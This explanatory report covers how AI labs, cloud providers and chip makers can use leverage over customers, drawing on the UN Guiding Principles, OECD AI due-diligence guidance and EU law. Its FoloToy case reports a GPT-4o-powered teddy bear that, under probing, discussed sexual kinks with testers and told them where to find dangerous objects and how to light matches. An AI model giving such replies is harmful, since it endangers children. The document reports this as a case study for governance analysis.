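# How AI labs and cloud providers use leverage over customers and compute suppliers

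## What leverage means and who holds it in AI

In business and human rights, the field that studies what companies owe to the people their business affects, leverage is a company's ability to change the wrongful conduct of another party that is causing harm. Most experience with it comes from older industries. A clothing brand has leverage over a factory that locks its fire exits if the factory needs the brand's orders, and a bank has leverage over a mining company that needs a loan. In AI, the same issue arises among the labs that train models, the companies that sell them chips and computing capacity, and the customers that build products on the models or use them in their work. A supplier in this chain may do nothing wrong itself, but its product may still contribute to harm that someone else causes.

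OpenAI faced the problem on a small scale in November 2025. The US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, had tested toys with built-in chatbots, including Kumma, a teddy bear that the Singapore company FoloToy ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The news agency AFP reported that when the researchers brought up "kink", the bear went into detail and asked about the user's preferences, and that at other points it told them where to find dangerous objects. It also explained how to find and light matches, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). The researchers got all of these responses by probing the toy, so PIRG's findings showed a danger to children but did not identify any child who had been harmed.

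Before cutting a customer off, a supplier that reads such a report can ask the customer's management for a repair plan with dates. It can also filter the model's output more strictly for that account, turn off features, cap the number of replies per hour, or forbid one use (a toy for small children, say) while allowing the rest. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, lists restrictions like these among the measures an AI company can take against misuse, with suspension as a further option.

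OpenAI suspended FoloToy, the maker of an AI teddy bear, Landymore reported in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught*. FoloToy halted all its sales and began a safety audit. The bear was soon on sale again, according to an AFP story that Malay Mail (2025) carried on 28 November, and FoloToy's website listed Coze, a platform of the Chinese company ByteDance, as the source of its chatbot. But the technology news site Futurism found that the web portal where owners choose the bear's model offered two of OpenAI's newest, GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.1 Instant. The reports may describe different settings of the same product. If AFP's account is right, OpenAI's leverage ended with the suspension because FoloToy had found another supplier. If Futurism's is right, FoloToy returned to OpenAI, whose leverage lay in whatever conditions it set for the return.

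### The UN Guiding Principles and Principle 19

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) is the usual starting point for judging what a company in OpenAI's position should do. John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, drew up the principles while he was the UN Secretary-General's Special Representative on business and human rights (2005 to 2011). The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them on 16 June 2011. The 31 principles are in three parts: states' duty to protect people from abuse by companies, companies' responsibility to respect human rights, and access to remedy for people whose rights a company has harmed.

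The Guiding Principles are not legally binding on companies, and their preamble rules out reading them as creating new obligations under international law. They set a standard of conduct expected of every company, whatever its size or sector, even where national law requires less. Each country's law still determines legal liability, though lawmakers have begun to write similar expectations into statutes.

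Principle 13 requires a company to address harm it is involved in through its own activities, including failures to act, or through its business relationships. These are its relationships with partners, entities in its value chain, and any other body, including a state, that is directly linked to its operations, products or services. The company should try to prevent or reduce harm that comes through such a relationship even if it has "not contributed to those impacts". To know about such harms, it needs due diligence, the continuing process of finding, preventing, tracking and reporting them.

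Principle 19 covers what the company should then do. Someone at the right level has to be in charge of the problem, with a budget and the power to decide. The appropriate action depends on whether the company causes the harm, contributes to it, or has only a direct link to it, and on "the extent of its leverage in addressing the adverse impact". Under the official commentary, a company has leverage where it has "the ability to effect change in the wrongful practices" of whoever causes the harm.

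The wording matters for AI because it makes leverage depend on whether conduct changes. A supplier that can close an account in seconds has a strong means of pressure, but it has leverage only if the customer stops the harmful practice to keep its access. If the customer carries on with a rival's model, the supplier has kept its own product out of the harm, which may be worth doing, but the people affected are no better off.

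The United Nations commentary sets out steps for a company that is directly linked to a harm but did not contribute to it. The company should use any leverage it has, and if it lacks leverage, it should look for ways to increase it, for instance by offering the other party training or incentives, or by joining with other actors. OpenAI, for example, might have offered FoloToy its own child-safety tests or gone to the shops that stock the bear. The company should consider ending the relationship only if it has no leverage and cannot build any, and it then has to weigh the harm that ending it might do. That harm is slight for a teddy bear but could be grave for a hospital whose staff have come to rely on a model.

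The sequence is harder to follow when the relationship is crucial, which the commentary defines as providing a product or service that is essential to the company's business and has no reasonable alternative source. Read literally, this definition fits a lab's dependence on its chip or cloud supplier better than its tie to a customer, because even a large customer provides revenue rather than a product or service. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change before it decides whether to leave. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether it can be undone. A company that stays must be able to show continuing efforts to reduce the harm, and must accept any reputational, financial or legal consequences.

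### Why responsibility does not depend on leverage

The term "leverage" replaced an older, looser phrase, "sphere of influence". In 2000 the UN Global Compact, a voluntary pledge for companies, asked its members to support human rights within their sphere of influence, and a UN expert body used similar words in its 2003 draft Norms for transnational corporations. People tended to picture the sphere as a set of rings, with a company's workers in the middle, then its suppliers, then the local community, and the company's responsibility decreasing with each ring.

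In a 2008 report to the Human Rights Council, Ruggie argued that the phrase "sphere of influence" conflated the harm a company is involved in with the leverage it has over others. If leverage alone created responsibility, a powerful company would have to answer for the conduct of everyone it could in theory persuade, even in matters unconnected to it. A government could also neglect its own duties in the hope that a rich investor would step in. Ruggie also considered proximity a poor guide to responsibility, since internet providers' breaches of privacy can endanger users far from any of their offices. A lab that sells access to a model over the internet is in much the same position.

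Under the Guiding Principles, a company's connection to a harm determines whether it is responsible at all, and its leverage is one of the factors that determine what it should do. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer, may have almost no leverage over a company that builds a fraud service on the model. This limits what the developer can usefully do, but it still has to consider whether it is involved. Suppose, by contrast, that a lab's model writes advertising copy for a delivery firm that cheats its drivers of their wages. The lab could perhaps threaten to withdraw the model until the firm pays, but the Principles do not call for this, because the model has nothing to do with the wages. The OECD likewise defines linkage by the relation between the harm and the company's own products, services or operations.

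The legal scholar Stepan Wood, by contrast, argued in 2012 that leverage can itself be a source of responsibility when a company has a morally significant connection to the victim or the wrongdoer, it could help without much burden, and the threat to human rights is substantial. On that view, the lab might well owe the drivers something. The disagreement matters less in AI than it might elsewhere, because in the cases that worry people most, the supplier's model or servers are usually running while the harm happens, which already links the supplier to it.

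### The OECD Guidelines and their application to AI

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct, which are recommendations from governments to companies, follow the same logic. Following them is voluntary, but the governments have committed to promoting them, and each has a National Contact Point, an office where people can complain that a company has failed to observe them.

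Companies long applied these ideas mainly to their suppliers. In the 2023 revision, governments made explicit that business relationships extend to those who receive, license, buy or use a company's products. That group includes the customers of AI suppliers, such as a developer that pays for access to a model, a licensee that adapts one and resells it, or a police force that rents cloud capacity for face recognition. OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations, had pressed for the revised text to cover the harms of technology along the whole value chain.

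The OECD applied the revised Guidelines to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which it released at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. It is voluntary too. A company that follows it would take six steps:

1. build responsible conduct into its policies and management systems;
2. identify and assess actual and potential harms;
3. stop, prevent and mitigate them;
4. track what it has done and with what result;
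5. communicate how it deals with harms;
6. provide remedy, or help to provide it, where appropriate.

The steps run at the same time and repeat, since a customer that looked harmless in January may look different in June. Leverage belongs mainly to the third step, for which the OECD lists ordinary tools such as talks with senior managers, contract terms, the promise of future orders, approaches to regulators, and a private or public warning that the relationship may end. It adds one that suits software. After a sale, a supplier can still withhold services that the system needs to run, such as updates, customer support or servers.

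The OECD guidance sorts companies into three groups. Group 1 supplies inputs and covers chip manufacturers, cloud and compute providers, data-labelling firms and investors. Group 2 designs, builds, deploys or operates AI systems, and can include companies that modify an existing model and put it back into service. Group 3 uses AI systems in its own operations, products and services, and includes banks and manufacturers as well as technology firms. The OECD warns that the groups are not rigid. FoloToy, which sold a toy containing someone else's model, could belong to Group 2 or Group 3. Most of the worked examples concern Group 2, so cloud providers and chip makers will find less that applies directly to them, although the OECD still expects them to carry out due diligence.

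AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a notice from Australia's National Contact Point, describes the OECD's guidance as the most comprehensive available on managing AI risk. OECD Watch welcomed the guidance's approach but was disappointed that it fails to identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment. The guidance leaves these out because the OECD chose a "risk-agnostic" approach, in which each company works out its own priority risks, so that the text would not become outdated. This has some merit in a field that changes from month to month, but it leaves much to the judgment of companies that may prefer not to look for risks.

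### Who pays whom, and who can switch what off

Six or more companies may stand between the factory that makes a chip and the person an AI system harms. The table shows a typical chain, from top to bottom.

| Link in the chain | Who pays it | What it can switch off or hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Cloud providers, data-centre owners, some labs | Future deliveries, software updates and support; as a rule, not chips already delivered |
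| Data-centre operator | Cloud providers and labs that lease space | Power, cooling and access to the building, within the terms of the lease |
| Cloud provider | Labs, deployers and other businesses | Computing capacity, storage and accounts |
| Lab | Resellers, deployers, individual subscribers | Access to models it hosts, or single features; not open-weight copies that others have downloaded |
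| Reseller | Deployers | Its own customers' accounts |
| Deployer (an organisation that puts a model to use in its own product, service or operations) | Its own customers, or taxpayers if it is a public body | The product, or one user's access to it |
| Affected person | No one | At most, their own use of the product |

Money moves up this chain, and each supplier can cut off the companies below it. One company often fills several places in the chain. Microsoft, Amazon and Google own data centres, rent out computing capacity, and resell other companies' models through their cloud services. Amazon, for example, supplies Anthropic with computing power and sells access to Anthropic's models. Amazon has also invested in Anthropic, so money moves down the chain as well. A lab that wants to put pressure on such a partner is dealing with its compute supplier, its reseller and its shareholder at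 once.

Payment gives the buyer some power too. A lab that spends billions on computing can take its next contract to another supplier, but it often has few alternatives. The OECD observes that only a handful of companies work at some stages of AI development, and names developers of general-purpose models and semiconductor manufacturers as suppliers that a customer may find difficult or impossible to leave. It also treats such companies as possible "control points", which are few in number, tied to many others, and already or soon subject to regulation and audits. A company can save effort by checking whether a control point does its own due diligence, instead of examining every firm behind it. The drawback is that the companies best placed to put pressure on others are also the hardest to influence.

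A lab's power to cut off access is most visible in its dealings with deployers, and contracts govern how fast the lab can use it. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated 28 August 2026, announced that the company intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had acquired. OpenAI proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, the longest notice its contract provided for. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, and cited earlier breaches of contract by Elon Musk's companies. Those companies also compete with OpenAI, and the dispute was about contract terms, not harm to particular people, so we can learn little from the case about leverage in the human rights sense. It does show that a cutoff can affect people beyond the deployer, since developers who used OpenAI's models through Cursor stood to lose that access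 regardless of their own conduct.

A lab can control an account without knowing who is behind it. Futurism reported that when PIRG tried signing up as a developer, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, and that only Anthropic asked what the testers meant to build and whether it was for minors. Further up the supply chain, a cloud provider may see only that a customer is using a lot of computing power, and a chip maker may not know who ends up using its chips.

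The person at the bottom of the chain usually has no contract with anyone above the deployer, and sometimes has none with the deployer either. A job applicant rejected by a screening system may never learn which model the employer used or whose servers it ran on. Parents paid FoloToy for the Kumma bear and FoloToy paid OpenAI, but the child who talked to the bear had no say. OpenAI acted after PIRG, which was outside the chain, bought the toy and published what the bear said.

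## What a supplier owes when a customer does harm

OpenAI did not design the Kumma bear or sell it to parents, but its model produced the replies that PIRG objected to. What a supplier in that position owes depends on how it is involved in the harm. A company may cause a harm, contribute to it, or be directly linked to it through a business relationship. To find out which applies, the supplier can take one specific harm and ask up to three questions about it, stopping at the first "yes":

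1. Would the supplier's own conduct have been enough to bring about the harm, without anything the customer did? Then the supplier causes it.
2. Did the supplier's conduct combine with the customer's to bring about the harm, or substantially help or encourage the customer to do it? Then the supplier contributes to it.
3. Does the harm still connect to the supplier's products, services or operations through the customer? Then the supplier is directly linked to it.

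If all three answers are "no", the supplier is not involved in that harm. "Conduct" here includes failures to act.

A supplier is rarely the sole cause of harm done by a customer. In 2017 advice on banks, OHCHR, the UN's human rights office, explained what it means to cause a harm, contribute to it or be linked to it. Its example of causing harm is a bank that discriminates against women in its own hiring. The OECD's AI example is a company that trains a generative model on its subscribers' private data without properly telling them, and then lets the data leak through the model's outputs. Most disputes about suppliers are over whether they contribute to a harm or are only linked to it.

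The OECD requires a contribution to be substantial, which excludes minor or trivial help. The Guiding Principles contain no explicit threshold, but OHCHR reaches much the same result by saying that a company contributes only if it makes the harm more likely. OHCHR B-Tech's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020), a paper from the UN project that applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies, says that a company can itself cause or contribute to harm that a third party does with its product. It counts product design, promotion, deployment, selling and licensing among the company's own activities, so a lab has to examine how it sold a model as well as how it built it.

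| Involvement | What the supplier has to do | Who provides remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Causes the harm | Stop or prevent the harm | The supplier |
| Contributes to the harm | Stop or prevent its own part, and use leverage to reduce the rest | The supplier for its part, and the customer |
| Directly linked to the harm | Use leverage, and build more if it has too little, so that the customer stops or prevents the harm | The customer; the supplier may help |

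Remedy means putting the people affected back, as far as possible, where they would have been without the harm. Under Principle 22, a supplier that causes or contributes to a harm must provide remedy or cooperate in providing it. A supplier that is only directly linked to the harm need not, although the OECD expects it to press the customer to put things right. How a supplier is classified can therefore cost or save it money, which helps explain why companies contest the classification. The customer remains responsible in either case. OHCHR notes, for example, that a bank's involvement does not shift the client's responsibility onto the bank. Courts apply their own tests for liability.

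### One surveillance product, two buyers

The OECD uses an invented example to illustrate the line between contribution and linkage. Company X sells an AI system for monitoring workers, which gathers data from cameras, emails, laptop programs and internal messages. The system can flag fatigue, aggression towards colleagues, misuse of company data, or frequent negative remarks about the employer. Company A, which has reportedly been fined for unlawful union busting and for monitoring workers without their informed consent, buys the system for a distribution warehouse. It then uses the system's analysis of workers' sentiment in deciding to dismiss people it believes are organising a union.

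Here the OECD finds that X contributes to the harm. The system's intended use was likely to hurt people, X did not build in sufficient safeguards, and it sold the system to a buyer whose record made the harm more likely. (This last reason holds only if the fines came before the sale, which the example leaves unclear.)

In the other version, X gives an academic institution access to the same system for a study of worker productivity. The institution also uses it to monitor its own employees without their informed consent. The OECD concludes that X did not substantially facilitate this harm, because the institution's reported use was unlikely to hurt anyone and the institution was not foreseeably a high-risk customer. The example ends there, but under the OECD's definition X would still be directly linked to the harm, because an institution it supplied used its system to cause it. X would have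 to press the institution to stop the monitoring and could withdraw access if the institution refused, but it would not owe the employees compensation.

Four factors separate the two sales, and each needs some adjustment for AI.

In the warehouse case, the intended use is the purpose X designed the system for, while in the academic case it is the purpose the buyer gave. A general-purpose model has no single designed purpose, so a lab has to rely mainly on what each customer plans to build. The seller also has to ask whether the stated purpose is credible, because otherwise any buyer could free the seller from responsibility by writing "research" on a form.

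The safeguards were equally weak in both cases, yet X contributes in only one of them, so in the OECD's view poor design alone does not determine whether a supplier contributes. This view is open to doubt, because a tool that reports disloyal remarks and never checks for consent makes secret monitoring easier at a university too, and X could have built it to run only after each worker had agreed.

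A buyer's record is often the easiest factor to check, since fines and court judgments tend to be public. But many AI customers are new companies with no record, so the seller has to give more weight to their planned use.

Foreseeability covers the harm the seller should have expected, including harm from improper use. The OECD gives numerous reports of the misuse of similar systems as an example of what makes a harm foreseeable. A company that launches an image generator today should therefore expect sexual misuse. What it can foresee about a particular buyer is a separate question. Shift's *Business Model Red Flags* (2026), a guide from a non-profit that specialises in the Guiding Principles, distinguishes sales to known business customers from sales to the general public. A company can investigate a business customer before signing a contract, but it can't investigate every member of the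 public, so it has to adapt the product, its terms or its warnings to the misuse it can expect from a minority. If it doesn't, it may contribute to the harm a user does to someone else. Labs sell both to businesses that build on their models and to members of the public who use their chatbots.

### When a link becomes a contribution

A supplier's involvement can change after the sale, even if its product and contract stay the same. The OECD illustrates this with Company Y, which is developing a system to detect skin cancer and buys labelled images from Company B. B's workers report that the graphic images have harmed their mental health, and B gives them no support. Y is directly linked to that harm. If Y keeps buying and does nothing to reduce the risk, it may over time come to contribute to the harm.

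Y is a buyer, but OHCHR had already applied the same reasoning to sellers in its advice on banks. When a bank learns that a client is doing harm with its money, it can raise the problem with the client's board, persuade other banks to join in, or make further finance conditional on a solution. If it takes no reasonable steps, it may eventually be contributing to the harm by helping it continue. OHCHR sets no deadline, but under Principle 19 the bank has less time to act the more severe the harm is.

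Two of OHCHR's examples show why conduct before the sale matters. In the first, a bank finances an infrastructure project that clearly risks displacing people. If the bank knew or should have known of the risk and did nothing to get the client to prevent it, the bank may have contributed to any displacement that follows. In the second, a client endangers workers by breaking safety standards it had agreed with its lenders. The bank has not contributed to the harm, but it has to use its leverage once it finds out. A lab that sets safety terms and checks a customer before giving it access is similar to the second bank, while a lab that does neither is closer to the first bank if that bank ignored the risk.

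General Electric faced this kind of misuse when it discovered that some facilities in India were illegally using its portable ultrasound machines to determine the sex of fetuses, so that families could abort girls. According to Shift, the company trained its sales agents better, put explicit warnings about the law in its sales contracts and on the machines, sought industry-wide action, and helped with a public education campaign on the rights of women and girls. Shift does not assess how well these measures worked, but measures like these distinguish a supplier that is trying to reduce a harm from one that only knows about it.

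Lawyers have disputed whether a company's knowledge of a harm should count at all. *Practical Definitions of Cause, Contribute, and Directly Linked* (2017), a discussion draft from the American law firm Debevoise, proposes that a company contributes to a harm when it materially increases the risk of that harm, whatever it knew. A company could then contribute to a harm no one could have foreseen, or know of a harm without being involved in it. Under this proposal, helping with a legitimate activity is not necessarily a contribution if the customer could reasonably have carried out the activity without the harm. Direct linkage depends on the benefit a company gets from the harm, so a link cannot turn into a contribution by degrees.

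Ruggie (2017) criticized the draft in a letter for an OECD workshop. He pointed out that its requirement of "mutual commercial benefit" for linkage would exclude many relationships that have caused companies trouble, such as those with state agencies that seek private information from internet companies. He also objected to its rejection of the continuum.

Debevoise has a point that a letter of complaint does not in itself make a harm more likely, but the two approaches differ less for AI services than they seem to. Unlike a manufacturer, which hands over a machine once, a cloud provider or lab supplies its service again with every request. If it does nothing after a credible warning, it keeps supplying the means for further harm, which can materially raise the risk even on Debevoise's test.

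### Three cases from AI

A cloud provider might rent servers to a website where users turn ordinary photographs of women into sexual images. The users and the site's operator do the harm, but the provider is linked to it from the first image because its machines generate the images. If the operator signed up as a photo-editing business and nothing suggested otherwise, the provider is only linked to the harm. If the site openly advertised "undressing" and one of the provider's salespeople arranged a discount for it anyway, the provider has contributed to the harm from the start.

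Now suppose a woman sends the provider the site's address and a fake picture of herself. If the provider forwards her complaint to the operator and then does nothing while the site keeps running, it is moving from being linked to the harm to contributing to it. It has little time to act, because the OECD cites explicit images made for sexual harassment and blackmail as an example of a grave harm, and no one can withdraw an image once others have copied it. The reasonable course is to suspend the image service while the provider investigates. If it has already contributed, it also owes the women part of the remedy, such as deleting the images it stores and paying a share of any compensation.

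A companion toy is a less clear-cut case because the customer means no harm. A lab sells model access to a company that makes a talking rabbit for four-year-olds. The company does little testing, and the rabbit tells a child where parents usually keep their pills. This is unsafe deployment, meaning use for a permitted purpose without adequate safeguards. The danger was foreseeable, since the OECD lists companionship for minors as a potentially high-risk use. If the toy maker described its product when it signed up and the lab supplied the model with its adult settings, the lab probably contributes to the harm. If the lab required a child-safety filter and the toy maker secretly turned it off, the lab is only linked to the harm until it finds out. If the toy maker concealed that the product was for children, much depends on whether the lab asked.

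Because the lab's model generates each reply, the lab can also filter replies to that account without the toy maker's agreement. It should do this at once to stop its own contribution to the harm. The lab uses leverage when it gets the toy maker to test the rabbit properly, warn parents, and, if necessary, recall the toys already sold.

In the third case, a lab supplies its model to a reseller that serves hundreds of businesses and reports only their total usage. One of those businesses is a debt collector that uses the model to send people false threats of arrest. Blind spots like this are common in the technology industry, according to *Best Practices for Human Rights Due Diligence in Tech Sales Channels*, a brief from the sustainability consultancy BSR. OHCHR explains that a company can be linked to a harm beyond its immediate client. The lab is therefore directly linked to the threats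 even if it has never heard of the debt collector.

At first the lab may be able to do little except ask the reseller which of its customers work in risky fields. Once a debt charity complains, the lab has to press the reseller to find the debt collector and stop it. The lab would be contributing to the harm if it had encouraged the problem, for example by paying bonuses for volume while waiving its own rules on who may buy. Its position would be even worse if it had chosen the reseller to avoid knowing about such problems. Shift describes a comparable scenario from the UN Global Compact, in which a company sets up a shell company to hide its sales of surveillance technology to repressive governments.

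A supplier can restrict whom a middleman sells to. Shift reports that in 2016 the drug company Pfizer announced it would sell certain drugs only to selected wholesalers, which had to certify that they would not resell them to US corrections departments for executions. A lab could ask its resellers for a similar certification, though it would still need a way to verify it.

### Knowledge, privacy and neutrality

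Many human rights groups hold that a supplier contributes to a harm if it knows about the harm and keeps supplying. Amnesty International's *JCB Off Track* (2021), on the British manufacturer whose bulldozers are used in the occupied Palestinian territories, argues that the company "cannot claim ignorance", because other organisations had publicised the harm and OHCHR had raised it directly with the company. BankTrack's *How banks contribute to human rights abuses*, by a group that campaigns on bank finance, describes how a bank that is linked to an abuse can come to contribute to it by failing to act. ECCHR's *Downstream due diligence in practice* (2023), from a legal organisation in Berlin, recommends that a supplier that still lacks enough leverage disengage responsibly from customers that refuse to respect human rights.

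Principle 19 supports most of this, but under it continued supply does not always count as contributing to the harm. A company may keep supplying an abusive customer as long as it can show that it is still trying to reduce the harm. According to Amnesty International, OHCHR found JCB "clearly and directly linked" to violations, which is a lesser degree of involvement than contributing to them. BankTrack's emphasis on the failure to act therefore fits the Principles better than a rule based only on what the supplier knew. But the rights groups are right to distrust efforts that never change anything. A supplier that has tried and failed to reduce the harm, and cannot find more leverage, has to consider ending the relationship.

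Infrastructure companies stress their customers' privacy and their own neutrality. A hospital or newspaper would not store files with a host that read them, and a host that judged its customers' purposes could end up censoring them on behalf of whoever complained most. The argument has a parallel in banking. BankTrack's *Banks and human rights* criticises a 2017 paper by the Thun Group, an informal group of banks, for assuming that banks would not generally cause or contribute to harm from their clients' operations. OHCHR advised the same year that banks can contribute to such harm through their finance.

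Due diligence under Principle 17 covers harm that a company is linked to through its services, including infrastructure services. It does not require a host to read every customer's files. A company with many customers may concentrate on those whose business or location carries the greatest risk, and it can learn a good deal from a customer's advertising, its ownership and outside complaints. Privacy is a human right, so a host has good reason not to search its customers' data at will, but privacy does not justify ignoring a credible complaint. Microsoft, for example, reviewed an Israeli military unit's use of its cloud after press reports in 2025.

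The neutrality argument is strongest when a service has many harmless uses. Under Debevoise's test, the host of a general photo editor does not necessarily contribute to the harm if a few users make sexual images with it, because photo editing can go on without those images. The host of a site that only offers "undressing" does not have this defence, because the site has no legitimate activity to support and the host's servers clearly increase the risk of harm.

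### Severity and the case for acting early

Some AI safety writers want suppliers to act earlier than the usual sequence of warnings and repair plans would allow, because some harms can't be undone. If a customer uses a model to help make a biological weapon, there may be no proof of harm until people die, so these writers would have the supplier restrict the account on strong suspicion.

The Guiding Principles give this view considerable support. Under Principle 24, a company that cannot deal with every harm at once should begin with those that are most severe or that a delay would make impossible to remedy, regardless of the customer's size or how easy the customer is to influence. The OECD illustrates the three parts of severity with AI examples. Gravity is high when a system helps to set prison sentences. The number of people affected is large when biased recommendations lead a welfare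 service to cancel aid for thousands of families. A harm may be beyond repair when a chatbot advises someone to hurt themselves.

The OECD also considers likelihood, which Principle 24 does not mention. A company that ranks risks by likelihood and severity together might put a rare catastrophe below a frequent nuisance. To guard against this, the OECD expects developers to monitor unlikely but very severe risks as well as likely but milder ones, and to have a process ready for whichever is more significant at the time. If significant harm is imminent or severe harm is already happening, it advises companies to halt deployment responsibly until they can manage the risk.

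Principle 17 also favours an early start, since due diligence covers potential harm and should begin as soon as possible in a new relationship. But Principle 24 covers which problem a company takes up first, not how much evidence justifies cutting off a customer, and Principle 19 requires the company to consider the harm that cutting the customer off would do. A vaccine researcher may ask a model some of the same questions as someone planning an attack. A short suspension with a prompt review suits such cases better than a permanent ban, because the supplier can reverse it if the suspicion proves wrong. For a misleading advertisement or a rude chatbot, the ordinary sequence of warnings is usually fast enough.

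OECD Watch has criticised the OECD's 2026 guidance for not listing AI risks that companies could then rank. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* reports a similar complaint from the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, which wanted concrete recommendations on labour rights and an acknowledgement of collective bargaining. OECD Watch also says the guidance only implies where other AI standards fall short on remedy and on consulting the people affected.

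It also criticises the guidance for failing to address governments as users of AI and as potential "mis-users" in repressive regimes. The test of involvement still applies, because a supplier's dealings with state bodies count as business relationships too. A supplier has to ask the same questions about a police force as about a warehouse operator, even if it believes that governments rather than vendors should set the limits on official use.

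## What the law requires of AI suppliers

Under the UN Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines, a supplier should act on harm that its customers cause. Binding law requires much less. As of December 2026, most AI statutes require a lab to document, test and report on its own models, and only a few require it to look at how customers use them.

### What the EU AI Act makes a lab hand over

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, puts most of its duties on "providers", companies that develop an AI system or model and put it on the market under their own name. It applies to providers wherever they are based, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

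Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform downstream providers, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. Downstream providers are companies that build the model into their own AI systems. The lab must tell them enough to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties. That information includes the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, and the lab's usage policy. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, warns companies against treating the Act as a problem only for OpenAI or Google, because the companies need these documents for their own compliance.

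Article 53 requires only the lab to share information with the other party. A toy maker does not have to tell a lab that its product is for small children, and the lab does not have to ask. The article does give customers some leverage over labs, because a downstream provider can complain to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, if a lab withholds information it is required to share.

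These duties have applied since August 2025, though labs have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Under *Article 113* of the Act, the Commission gained the power to fine model providers on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence need not supply the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

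### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate others. Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, including with simulated attacks, to assess and reduce EU-wide risks, to report serious incidents, and to keep the models secure. These risks include those that come from a model's use, so a lab has to consider its customers in the assessment. But the article does not mention checks on individual customers, and a teddy bear that makes rude remarks is unlikely to count as a systemic risk.

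The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 that fills in the detail. Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code's examples of safeguards include limiting access to vetted users and monitoring the model's inputs and outputs. Its examples of monitoring after release include gathering information on breaches of the lab's usage rules. A lab can choose other methods, so these examples are closer to suggestions than to a duty to screen customers.

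A lab that does not sign the code has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act note that such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a signatory complies with the law.

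### When a customer becomes a provider

A customer can take on a provider's duties by changing the model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens when the customer's further training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that means more than about 3.3 × 10²⁴, far beyond ordinary fine-tuning. A customer that crosses the threshold has duties only for its own changes. The threshold is easy to apply but a poor measure of danger, because a customer can weaken a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that computing power without becoming its provider.

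Under Article 25, a customer can also become the provider of a high-risk AI system without training the model further. For example, a company that starts using a general office chatbot to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the chatbot's purpose to recruitment, which is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

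The company that first sold the chatbot must then help the new provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, defines this help as technical documentation, a warning about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. A company that supplies a model or other component for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and help it will give. The Omnibus added fines for breaking either duty.

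But the original seller escapes the duty to help if it clearly specifies that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Article 25 does not require the seller to check whether they comply. The easiest course for a cautious legal department is to put the ban in the terms of service and do nothing more.

None of Article 25 applies yet. The European Union postponed it, along with the other main duties for high-risk systems, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt until their makers significantly change the design, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

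### The ban on sexual deepfakes

When the European Union postponed those duties, it added one that deals directly with misuse. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as any system that can readily and repeatedly produce such material if this was reasonably foreseeable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

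The provider must plan for foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get round its filters, and correct misuse that it observes or others report. If a provider keeps control of its system, for instance by offering it through a website, the recitals (the explanatory part of the law) suggest that it follow up cases of misuse, within the limits of privacy law. The maximum fine is 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher.

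This ban is the closest the AI Act comes to making a supplier responsible for what its users do, but it applies only to those who market or use an AI system. A cloud company that only rents servers to an "undressing" site is therefore probably outside it. A lab that sells bare access to an image model might argue that it is outside the ban too, because the Act treats a model as a component of a system, but that argument fails once the lab adds its own app or web interface.

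### Due diligence that stops at the customer

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024), has more in common with the Guiding Principles than any other EU law. It requires very large companies to find and deal with harm to people and the environment. Its current text covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, and non-EU companies with turnover above €1.5 billion within the EU. The biggest cloud providers far exceed these thresholds, but many AI developers are well below them.

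The directive covers a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities". This chain includes design, raw materials, manufacturing and the development of a service on the supply side, but only partners that distribute, transport or store a product on the company's behalf on the customer side. The directive does not cover what buyers do with the product. It could apply to the OECD's invented company that bought labelled images from a firm whose workers were traumatised, if that company were large enough, but not to the one whose monitoring software a warehouse used to dismiss union organisers.

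The exclusion dates from 2024, and the 2026 amendments left it unchanged. Some member states had strongly opposed covering customers, according to *Will the EU turn a blind eye to human rights impacts*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' human rights records. The centre also published a letter calling for technology companies to consider harmful end uses before dealing with high-risk clients. The campaigners lost this argument, although the directive still lets member states adopt stricter rules for specific products, services or situations.

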